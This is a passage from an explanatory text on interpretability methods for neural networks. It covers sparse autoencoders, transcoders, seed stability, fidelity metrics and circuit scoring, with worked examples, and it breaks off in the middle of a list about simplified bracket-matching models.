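Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Jeffrey Elman used this method in 1991 to follow the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word.

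For any given number of directions, principal components reconstruct the activations with the smallest possible squared error. Someone who uses them as features assumes that the directions with the most variation matter most, and that the network's features are at right angles. Both assumptions can be false. If the cat, French and code features are independent and equally common, the activations vary by the same amount in every direction, so every pair of perpendicular axes fits equally well, and no pair can separate three features. The method also doesn't select for descriptions in which only a few components are active at a time, and the directions with the most variation in one dataset may matter less in another.

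### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can have many more features than the network has neurons, but it uses only a few of them for each input. It has two steps:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations, f says how active each feature is, and x̂ is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise

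loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the sum of the squared reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes active features. In the basic version, S(f) is the sum of the feature activations, and λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. A TopK autoencoder instead keeps only the k most active features for each input, and a JumpReLU autoencoder gives each feature its own threshold, below which its activation is set to zero.

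The method assumes that the network's activations are sums of a few directions from a long list. When that is true, the penalty helps find those directions. In the cat example, an autoencoder with one feature for each concept can describe a French text with a single active feature, while describing it with neurons takes two. If each active feature adds 0.1 to the penalty, the total is 0.1 instead of 0.2.

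The same penalty can also favour features that the network doesn't have. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical network that represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six features can learn each colour and each shape, and needs two active features for a blue square. An autoencoder with nine features can learn every combination, such as "blue square", and needs only one active feature. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the larger autoencoder has the lower penalty, even though it has no feature for blue.

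Leask and colleagues tested whether real autoencoders combine concepts in this way. They took an autoencoder with 49,152 features, trained on the small language model GPT-2, and trained a second autoencoder on its decoder directions. The second autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts are therefore informative, but they don't fully describe the features, because the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

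Small autoencoders, by contrast, leave out some features. One with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure". Another with 768 features had nothing similar and reconstructed the activations considerably worse where that phrase appeared. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size is likely to give a complete list of indivisible features, and advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

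### Training the same autoencoder twice

A number called the seed sets the random weights from which an autoencoder starts training. If autoencoders discovered the network's own features, the seed should make little difference. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed.

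They then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that were most similar overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. A feature counted as shared if both its encoder and its decoder had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its partner's. That allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, which is much closer than chance would usually produce, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to a right angle.

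Only 42% of the features were shared across runs. For a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. Even with nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of a typical run's features appeared in no other run.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported that its training was robust to the random seed. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies used smaller autoencoders, with ReLU instead of TopK. In their own experiments, ReLU autoencoders agreed more across seeds than TopK ones, and smaller autoencoders agreed more than larger ones.

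Many of the features that appeared in only one run made sense to people. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the other run had no counterpart. A researcher who trained only one autoencoder could easily have taken this feature as a discovery about the network. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of what the network uses.

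Later work makes the instability look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The 75% figure is not directly comparable with the 42%, because they used a different model and compared only decoder directions.

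Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features, the ones that kept reappearing, damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable features. They removed more of the unstable features because those are active less often. The unstable features also tended to record trivial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

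The unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered mostly the same part of the activation space. Similarly, two surveyors could map the same field using different axes, one north and east, the other north-east and north-west. A researcher can therefore be somewhat confident that the network uses this part of the space, but not that any particular axis within it is a unit of the network.

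### A transcoder feature that the network lacks

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network. A transcoder imitates a calculation: it reads the input x of an MLP and predicts the output y. The objective is almost the same:

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ S(f)

where ŷ is the predicted output. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a feature can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. Their penalty flattens out as a feature becomes more active, so that every clearly active feature costs about the same.

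Replacing x with y in the loss, which turns an autoencoder into a transcoder, makes a larger difference than it seems to. Olah argues that poorly chosen autoencoder features may make a network's calculation hard to follow, but they still describe what the activations contain. A transcoder can produce the right outputs by a different method from the network's and so give a false account of the calculation.

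He demonstrated this with a network that computes absolute values. For each input x, the network calculates ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so an input of −0.4 gives 0 + 0.4 = 0.4. Each input is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these examples recovers almost exactly the network's own features, one for positive and one for negative values of each input.

Olah then repeated one data point, whose first three inputs are 1 and the rest 0, so that it made up 5% of the examples. The network handles this point like any other, but the transcoder gained a new feature that is active on the repeated point and produces all three outputs at once. The transcoder's features for the three separate inputs also changed and were no longer active on that point.

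A simplified version with invented weights shows how this can work. It uses only the first three inputs and ignores negative values. One feature computes ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) and adds it to all three outputs. Another computes ReLU(x1 − x2 − x3) and adds it to the first output only. The second and third outputs each have a similar feature.

The simplified model correctly outputs (1, 1, 1) for the repeated point (1, 1, 1), because the shared feature gives 1 and the others give 0. Its output for (0.5, 0, 0) is also correct. But for (1, 1, 0), every feature gives 0, so the simplified model outputs (0, 0, 0), while the real network outputs (1, 1, 0). If two inputs are rarely active together, this error adds very little to the training loss.

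The invented feature lowers the loss because of the sparsity penalty and the repetition together. Suppose again that each active feature adds 0.1 to the loss. On the repeated point, a transcoder that works like the network has three active features and a penalty of 0.3, while the one with the invented feature has a penalty of 0.1. This difference of 0.2 applies to 5% of the examples, so it lowers the average loss by 0.01. Without the penalty there would be no difference, and if the point almost never occurred the effect on the average would be negligible. Olah varied the penalty and the frequency of the repeated point, and found that their product determined whether such features formed.

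A feature for a single data point can be correct, because real networks probably memorise some examples, and an accurate transcoder should then have features for them. But a researcher who finds such a feature cannot tell from the transcoder alone whether the network memorised the example or only the transcoder did.

### Matching the Jacobian

The transcoder's output on the repeated point is correct, so checking it does not reveal the invented feature, but changing the point slightly does. If x1 falls from 1 to 0.9, the real network's output changes from (1, 1, 1) to (0.9, 1, 1). The invented feature now gives 0.9 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.9, so the transcoder's output is (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The transcoder's second and third outputs therefore depend on the first input, unlike the real network's.

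The Jacobian is a table of these sensitivities, with one entry for each input-output pair. At the repeated point, the network's table for the first three inputs has 1s where an input is paired with its own output and 0s elsewhere. The simplified transcoder's table has 1s everywhere, so six of its nine entries are wrong.

Olah proposed adding the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss. In the simplified example, this squared difference is 6 at the repeated point. The invented feature lowers the original loss by only 0.2 there, so it raises the total loss once the new term's weight exceeds 0.2/6 (about 0.033). In Olah's experiment, the added term removed the invented feature, although the features for the three inputs remained slightly distorted.

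Computing the full tables for a real model would take a lot of computation. Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's openly available models, has 2,560 inputs and outputs in each MLP, so each table has about 6.5 million entries for every token. A method that takes less computation is to change the input slightly in a random direction and compare how the two outputs change. Averaging over many directions gives the same penalty.

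The remedy may not work as well in real models, for two reasons. A transcoder could reduce the mismatch by using features that have large weights but are barely active, so they affect the sensitivities without adding much to the sparsity penalty. Exact matching may also be undesirable if the network uses superposition, because the transcoder would have to copy the interference between features as well as the features. Olah describes his results as very preliminary.

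### Transcoder features that copy neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined what transcoders add to the neurons a model already has. Other researchers had recently traced sparse mechanisms using neurons alone, which raised doubts about whether transcoders were necessary.

In the models they studied, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative. They treated the two signs as separate features and typically kept only the 32 to 128 strongest activations for each token. They then looked for "neuron features", transcoder features whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of the same neuron. The cosine similarity had to exceed 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis.

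They examined 13 published transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. With the stricter threshold of 0.7, neuron features made up 4% to 31% of all features in the second half of each model's layers. But they were active far more often than other features, so they accounted for 14% to 59% of feature activations there. This share was above half in seven of the 13 transcoders. It was often much lower in early layers.

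Neuron features also explained most of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only 0.05. This is partly expected because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from neurons, so a feature that copies an active neuron will match some of it. The low similarity for the other features is more worrying, though superposition could account for some of the mismatch.

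### Reconstruction error and predictions

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons and transcoders on two metrics, for which lower values are better. The fraction of variance unexplained measures how badly an imitation reconstructs the MLP's output. The KL divergence measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the imitation replaces the MLP.

Keeping the strongest neurons and discarding the rest did badly on both measures, as Ameisen and colleagues had found. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear correction that adjusts the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but still had a much higher reconstruction error. The same pattern appeared in the other models they tested. Further corrections reduced the reconstruction error without improving the KL divergence.

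They infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour. That is plausible, but the comparison may favour the neurons, because the correction was trained partly to reduce KL divergence. A fairer test would give the transcoders the same extra training.

A third measure, the replacement score, assesses how completely a traced mechanism accounts for an output. On this measure, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders did better than neurons when a typical number of features was active, but TopK transcoders did not.

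### Which transcoder features recur

Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the seed test on transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B. They trained pairs of TopK transcoders of several sizes and counted the features that closely matched a feature in the other run:

| Features in each transcoder | Recur in the other run | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
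| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Neuron features made up 78% of the recurring features in the smallest transcoders and 48% in the largest. Making a transcoder about 30 times larger little more than doubled the number of recurring features. The largest had 22,000, not many more than the 20,480 features the layer's neurons provide, counting each sign separately.

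JumpReLU transcoders gave a different result. One with about 262,000 features had 67,000 that recurred but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least four fifths of the recurring features were not neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what these other features are. Their claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP is therefore much better supported for TopK transcoders than for JumpReLU ones.

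The starting weights explain part of the difference. In a TopK transcoder, the encoders of neuron features ended almost at right angles to their random starting directions, while those of other features kept a median cosine of 0.48 with theirs. Training changed many of these other features so little that a different seed was bound to produce different ones. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most of the active features moved far from where they started.

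Shabalin and Piotrowski also initialized some transcoders with the neurons' directions instead of random ones. The share of features whose encoder had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss sooner. By changing the starting weights, a researcher can therefore get two equally accurate transcoders, only one of which is made mostly of features that resemble neurons.

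Some neuron features affect the model's behaviour. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that matched these neurons, and removing the features' contributions reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

### The case for learned features

Transcoders represent narrow concepts better than neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for features that detect 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". For each pair, they took the best single feature and checked whether the text that activated it most contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, the text contained the pair for 76% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. The figure was only 22% for a transcoder for Qwen 3 4B and 3% for one trained with a simpler objective, so the advantage depends heavily on how the transcoder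 was trained.

The word pairs also show the limits of a common test called probing, in which a researcher uses a few features to predict whether a text contains some concept. On 113 other tasks, neurons did at least as well as transcoders in every model tested. But probes using neurons also detected the word pairs almost perfectly, even though hardly any neuron was specific to a pair, because the neurons were acting as proxy features. Success at probing therefore does not show that a neuron or a transcoder feature represents a concept.

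Learned features are also easier to interpret than neurons across their full range of activity. In one test, a language model saw ten texts that activated one neuron or learned feature and ten that activated another, and had to decide which of the two a new text activated. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the texts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when the texts came from the whole range. Someone who looks only at a neuron's strongest activations may therefore give it a label that doesn't fit its weaker ones.

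Transcoders can sometimes separate the different jobs of a polysemantic neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer were active, and none of them stood for red alone. The transcoder had features that stood for red alone, each combining two to four neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski accept this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can clarify what neurons do, but they are not sure that the model itself represents such features separately.

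Ameisen and colleagues defend learned features on practical grounds. They acknowledge that neurons can still give useful insights, but think a cross-layer transcoder is worth training because the resulting mechanisms are simpler and easier to interpret. This is a good reason to use one to generate hypotheses, but a weaker reason to believe them, since the invented feature in the absolute-value example was also simple and easy to interpret.

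High interpretability scores aren't enough to justify a choice of features either. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. They also point out that a description can accurately predict when a feature is active even if the network never uses that feature.

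For a question about the late layers of a model, the strongest neurons are a sensible starting point because they take little work to use and are certainly part of the network. A transcoder is more useful for narrow concepts, or when a neuron seems to have several functions. A researcher whose explanation relies on a learned feature that matches no neuron should at least check that the feature reappears with a different seed, then change it to see whether the network responds as predicted.

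## Measuring how well the simplified model matches

Neurons did better than transcoders on one of Shabalin and Piotrowski's measures and worse on another. Fidelity measures can give conflicting results like this because they test different things. In the table, f(x) is the target's output for an input x, and g(x) is the simplified model's output. For language models, p and q are the probabilities that the original and simplified models assign to each possible next token. A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour.

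| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | share of inputs for which g(x) = f(x) | How often do the two give the same verdict? |
| R² | 1 − average of (f(x) − g(x))² / variance of f(x) | How much of the variation in the target's outputs does the model reproduce? |
| Fraction of variance unexplained | 1 − R² | How much of that variation does it miss? |
| Top-1 agreement | share of prompts for which p and q have the same most likely token | How often do the two have the same first choice? |
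| KL divergence | Σ p × ln(p/q), summed over tokens | How far apart are the two full sets of probabilities? |
| Normalised circuit score | (circuit − empty baseline) / (full model − empty baseline) | How much of the network's performance on a task survives when only the circuit is working? |

### High scores from uninformative models

Suppose a lender's system refuses 950 of 1,000 applicants. A surrogate that refuses everyone agrees with the system 95% of the time but explains none of the 50 approvals. A second surrogate matches 40 of the 50 approvals but also approves 60 people whom the system refused. It agrees only 93% of the time, even though, unlike the first, it captures something about how the system selects applicants. Reporting agreement separately for approvals and refusals shows this difference. The first surrogate matches 0% of approvals and 100% of refusals, while the second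 matches 80% and 94%.

A surrogate must do better than a constant guess to get a high R², but one crude distinction can be enough. Suppose half the applicants are existing customers whose scores average 10, the other half are new customers whose scores average 0, and the variance within each group is 1. The total variance is 26. A surrogate whose only feature is the applicant's group accounts for 25 of that, so its R² is 0.96, even though it can't explain why one new customer scores higher than another.

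### Matching a network without matching its accuracy

Eshbaugh measures how closely a linear surrogate matches a network with a linearity score, the R² between the network's predictions and those of the best linear surrogate. Some of the surrogates matched their network closely but predicted the real quantity less well than a linear baseline trained directly on the data.

The first test used an artificial curve, y = x sin(x) plus noise. The network predicted it with an R² of 0.98, and its linearity score was −0.01, as expected for a curve that no straight line fits. In the second test, a network predicted medical insurance costs. Its linearity score was 0.92, so the surrogate matched it closely. But against the real costs, the surrogate had an R² of only 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the linear baseline and 0.87 for the network.

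The network's advantage over the baseline must come from something a linear model can't represent, because the baseline is already the best linear predictor for the data used to fit it. The surrogate is linear too, so the advantage lies in the 8% of the network's variation that the surrogate misses.

For the same reason, the surrogate could be expected to do worse than the baseline, but the size of the gap is surprising. If all these scores came from the same data and exact fits, adding a linear correction to the network could raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98. That is hard to believe for medical costs, so part of the gap probably comes from how Eshbaugh fitted the surrogate or from scoring it on different data. The main conclusion holds even if the true gap is small.

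The third test used California house prices. Within the range of incomes used for training, the linearity score was about 0.65 and the surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network. At the highest incomes, which were outside that range, the linearity score was almost the same, but the surrogate predicted prices more accurately than the network.

### Comparing probabilities

Top-1 agreement measures only whether the two models have the same most likely token. Suppose the original gives two tokens probabilities of 51% and 49%, and the simplified version gives them 49% and 51%. The most likely tokens differ, although the KL divergence is only 0.0008. If the original gives 95% and 5% and the simplified version gives 55% and 45%, the most likely token is the same, but the KL divergence is 0.41, about 500 times larger.

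Someone who always takes the most likely token would notice only the first of these differences, while someone who draws many answers at random would mostly notice the second. KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it is largest when the simplified version gives a very low probability to a token that is likely under the original.

### Replacing one layer or all of them

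To test a transcoder on a single layer, a researcher gives it the layer's true input and compares its output with the MLP's. If she replaces the MLP in every layer, each transcoder receives an input that already contains the errors of the earlier ones. For example, if a signal passed through 17 transcoders and each preserved 98% of what it received, only 71% would be left. Real errors point in many directions, so they can partly cancel out. Another problem is that the transcoders were trained on the original network's activations, and the altered network gives them kinds of activations they have not seen.

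Ameisen and colleagues measured both kinds of match on an 18-layer language model. Their largest cross-layer transcoder for this model had 10 million features and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. When its features replaced all the MLPs, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of prompts. The replacement model still used the original attention layers, which move information between tokens.

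The prompts were excerpts of general text, and Ameisen and colleagues kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. This filter removed the easiest cases, where agreement would probably have been higher.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reported a much higher figure in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a study of how language models store and use facts about a user. They replaced the MLPs of Qwen-3 0.6B, a small model, with a separate transcoder for each layer, and reported 98.7% top-1 agreement. They used 50 prompts for each of three tasks, so 98.7% corresponds to 148 matches out of 150.

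The two percentages are not comparable. Mao and colleagues ended each prompt with a fixed piece of formatting and compared only the token that came next. In one of the tasks, the model had only four valid answers: add, update, delete or none. The underlying models and the types of transcoder also differed. To find out which type of transcoder is better, someone would have to test both on the same model and prompts.

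### Error terms

A researcher who wants to explain a particular output needs a replacement model that at least produces that output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a "local" replacement model for each prompt. To each layer's reconstructed output, they add an error term equal to the difference between the true output and the reconstruction on that prompt. They also fix the attention patterns and some scaling factors at their values from the original model.

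Suppose an MLP outputs 5 and the transcoder outputs 4.2. Adding an error term of 0.8 brings the total to exactly 5. A useless transcoder that always outputs 0 would also match exactly once its error term of 5 was added. The error term also applies only to this prompt. If the MLP outputs 3 on another prompt and the transcoder outputs 3.5, adding the old error term of 0.8 gives 4.3, which is further from 3 than the uncorrected 3.5.

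The exact match is therefore no evidence that the transcoder is good. Mao and colleagues use error terms to trace mechanisms but do not mention them when describing their agreement test, so it is unclear whether the test included them. If it did, we could learn very little about the transcoders from the 98.7% agreement.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a local replacement model relies on its error terms. The replacement score is the share of all paths of influence from the prompt to the output, weighted by strength, that passes through no error term. The completeness score, which gives partial credit, is the share of the input to each step that does not come from error terms, with more weight on the steps that affect the output most.

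| Type of transcoder | Replacement score | Completeness score | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 | 2.3 steps |
| Separate for each layer | 0.37 | 0.78 | 3.7 steps |

The replacement scores differ much more than the completeness scores. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is because shorter paths are less likely to pass through an error term. A rough calculation supports this. If 80% of the influence avoids error terms at each step, about 60% avoids them over 2.3 steps (0.8^2.3). With 78% and 3.7 steps, the figure is about 40%. Both results are close to the reported replacement scores, so most of the improvement could come from shorter paths rather than better features.

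Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may not be the paths the network uses. On a prompt about capital cities, the separate transcoders showed a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in a single layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this can hide how features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other from layer to layer.

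These scores also depend on how much of the traced mechanism a researcher keeps. For one prompt, the completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes (the features and other items in the diagram), 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. An average score can hide complete failures. When a prompt asked for malware in oddly capitalised and misspelled words, almost everything at those words was an error term, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused.

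Shi and colleagues warn against treating different measures of what a simplified model leaves out as estimates of the same quantity. In the 18-layer model, the reconstruction error was 11.5%, but 39% of the path influence went through error terms. For a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers judged that their diagrams gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

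Features can raise explained variance even when they have little effect on the network's output. Shi and colleagues cite a case from *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, in which the direction with the most variance had no effect on the network's output after the first token. An autoencoder trained to reconstruct the activations used 593 features for that direction, while one trained to preserve the network's output used two.

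### Scoring a circuit

To score a circuit, a researcher disables the rest of the network and measures how well it still performs the task. A common test sentence is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which should continue with "Mary". The researcher takes the full network's raw score for "Mary", called a logit, and subtracts its logit for "John". She repeats this with only the circuit working, then with everything disabled to get the empty baseline.

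If the difference is 3 for the full network, 2.5 for the circuit and 1 for the empty baseline, the normalised score is (2.5 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 0.75. Some researchers do not subtract the baseline, which gives 2.5/3 ≈ 0.83 for the same circuit.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) averages the differences over all inputs before dividing, while *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calculates a fraction for each input and averages the fractions. Suppose the baseline is 0, the full network scores 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit scores 2 and 1. The first method gives 3/5 = 0.6, and the second gives 0.75. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also calculates a second score with only the circuit disabled. A good circuit should have a first score near 1 and a second score near 0. The second score is also called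 completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness score for error terms.

A circuit can score above 1 if the disabled parts of the network normally reduce its effect. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another. A score of exactly 1 can also hide errors that cancel out in the average, such as when the full network scores 3 on each of two prompts and the circuit scores 5 and 1. Researchers can catch this by also reporting the typical error on individual prompts.

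### How the method of removal changes the score

There are several ways to disable part of a network, and the choice affects the score. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices that a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into attention heads or neurons
- whether to disable whole components, single connections or complete paths
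- what to put in place of the removed activations
- whether to do this at every token or only at certain ones
- whether to remove information from a normal prompt, or restore it to a "corrupted" prompt with the relevant details changed
- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

Researchers compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. They then tested published circuits, including the one for the sentence about John and Mary, and found that scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes.

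To see how the replacement values matter, suppose component A adds 2 to the network's preference for "Mary" when "Mary" is the correct next word and subtracts 2 when "John" is correct. Component B adds 1 on every prompt. When "Mary" is correct, the total preference is 3. A researcher proposes that A alone is the circuit.

If she disables components by setting them to zero, the circuit gives 2 and the empty baseline is 0, so the score is 2/3. If she instead replaces their activations with their averages over many prompts, a disabled B still adds 1 and a disabled A adds 0. The circuit then gives 3 and the baseline is 1, so the score is (3 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 1. Setting B to zero tests whether A produces the whole preference for "Mary", while using the average tests only whether A produces the part that depends on the sentence. Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit has to perform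 depends partly on how components are disabled.

The choice between components and connections has a similar effect. The researchers who proposed the circuit for the John and Mary sentence specified particular connections but tested it by disabling whole components. This leaves every connection between the remaining components working, including any that aren't in the proposed circuit.

The same problem affects loss recovered, a common score for autoencoders that compares how much the model's prediction error rises when a reconstruction replaces the activations with how much it rises when the activations are removed. Suppose the error is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the reconstruction, 8.0 with zeros in place of the activations, and 4.0 with their averages. The reconstruction recovers (8.0 − 3.2)/(8.0 − 3.0) = 96% of the loss compared with zeros, but only 80% compared with averages. Shi and colleagues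 note that published studies use both baselines, so scores based on zeros and scores based on averages need to be interpreted separately.

### Circuit scores since 2024

Later work has confirmed that circuit scores can depend heavily on what replaces the removed activations. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) normally replaces them with values from a corrupted prompt. When it used averages instead, two circuits for completing code documentation scored 0.00, while a circuit for the same task in another model still scored 0.92.

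Some findings hold when the method changes. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add 1 to every sum. Disabling certain attention heads made it return to ordinary addition on every test question, whether the replacement values were zeros, averages or values chosen for each question. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeated its main experiments with averages instead of zeros, because zero is arbitrary and may not be neutral for the network.

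Replacing supposedly irrelevant activations with their averages is also a lenient test. A stricter test replaces each one with its value on another text chosen at random. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found this test much harder to pass.

Researchers have also started to report more than one number. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) gives the circuit size needed to reach each of several target scores of 85% or more, so the result doesn't depend on a single cut-off. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports KL divergence, accuracy and size, and compares each circuit with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. All 75 of its circuits beat every random set. Beating random sets is a useful but low minimum standard, because a small random set of connections is unlikely to perform any task.

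### Surrogates that match on every input

All the measures so far depend on a sample of inputs. A stricter requirement is that the surrogate must give the same output as the system for every possible input. The toy loan network from the first section has such a surrogate:

- If debt is at most a third of income, the score is income/2 − debt.
- If debt is between a third and a half of income, the score is 1.5 × income − 4 × debt.
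- If debt is at least half of income, the score is income − 3 × debt.

These rules reproduce the network's scores in both of the earlier examples. Each rule covers one combination of units with outputs above zero. Two units have at most four combinations, but 30 can have about a billion, so a full list of rules soon becomes harder to understand than the network.

A smaller exact surrogate may exist if the system contains redundant parts, such as two units that always do the same thing. A researcher can look for one with combinatorial optimisation, which searches a very large set of options and can prove that it has found the best one. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, list compressing a model without changing its behaviour as a task suited to this approach.

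The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Many of these problems are NP-hard, which means that every known method guaranteed to solve them has a running time that grows extremely fast with the size of the problem in the worst case. Vidal and Ferry point out that many large cases can be solved in practice, because leading programs for one major class of these problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. But they still consider scale an important challenge, and modern language models are far larger than the toy network.

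Exact equivalence would leave no doubt that the surrogate's outputs match the original system's, but the surrogate could still reach them by different steps, as the two sorting programs did. Exact equivalence is most useful when the system is small and a single wrong answer would have serious consequences. For a large system, a researcher usually has to accept an approximate match and describe it carefully.

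### What a report of fidelity should state

A reader needs the following information to interpret a score:

- The exact formula, including any baseline and whether the average came before or after the division.
- The number and source of the inputs, any filter applied to them, and whether the researcher also used them to fit the model.
- The score of a trivial alternative, such as a constant guess or a random circuit of the same size.
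- Separate results for rare and common outcomes, and the typical error on individual inputs as well as the average.
- How much of the system the simplified model replaced, and whether error terms corrected its output.
- For a circuit, its size, the method of removal, and the score under at least one other method.
- The accuracy of the system, the surrogate and a simple baseline against real outcomes, if the report makes any claim about the world.

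A short report on the second lending surrogate might read, "On 1,000 applications not used for fitting, the surrogate agreed with the system on 93%. A model that refused every application would have agreed on 95%. The surrogate matched 40 of the system's 50 approvals and 890 of its 950 refusals."

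## Testing on unfamiliar inputs

The 1,000 applications in that example came from the same kind of people as the applications used to fit the surrogate. If the lender began lending to students, the 93% agreement might not hold for them. Researchers also make many simplifications by keeping the features that vary most in familiar data. A feature that matters only on unusual inputs hardly varies in that data, so these methods drop it first.

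Suppose a network's output is the sum of two independent internal features, each with an average of 0. On familiar inputs, the first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.01. A simplified model that keeps only the first feature has an R² of 1 − 0.01/1.01, or about 0.99. On new inputs where both features have a variance of 1, its R² falls to 0.5 because it lacks the second feature. The feature it keeps does affect the output, unlike the proxy feature that caused the surrogate's R² to fall to −0.81 in the bank example.

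### Matching brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested simplified models on a task with known rules. They trained a small transformer on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and a depth (the number of brackets open at a given point) of up to 10. The network reads a string from left to right and predicts the next symbol. To predict a closing bracket, it has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers scored only predictions of closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after the matching opening brackets.

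The network has two layers. The first appears to work out the depth at each position, and the second uses the depth to find the matching bracket. The second layer computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" for each position it can look back to. Both are lists of 32 numbers. For each key, it multiplies the query and key number by number and adds the results to get a score. Positions with higher scores receive more attention, meaning they contribute more to the prediction.

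The test sets differed from the training strings in specific ways. The examples below assume a training set that contains `(){}` and `{()[]}` and has a maximum depth of two.

| Test set | Example | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | `{}[]` | Only the types of bracket |
| Unseen structures | `{[]}({})` | The order of opening and closing |
| Unseen depth | `(){[{}]}` | A depth of three |

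In the real experiment, the unseen-depth strings went up to 20 deep. The original network was perfect on familiar structures, almost perfect on unseen structures, and about 75% accurate on unseen depths.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer in three ways:

- Singular value decomposition, which is closely related to principal component analysis, finds the directions that account for most of the keys and queries. The researchers computed these directions from 1,000 training strings and discarded the rest.
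- Clustering sorts the keys and queries from the same strings into groups. The researchers replaced each key or query with the centre of the nearest group.
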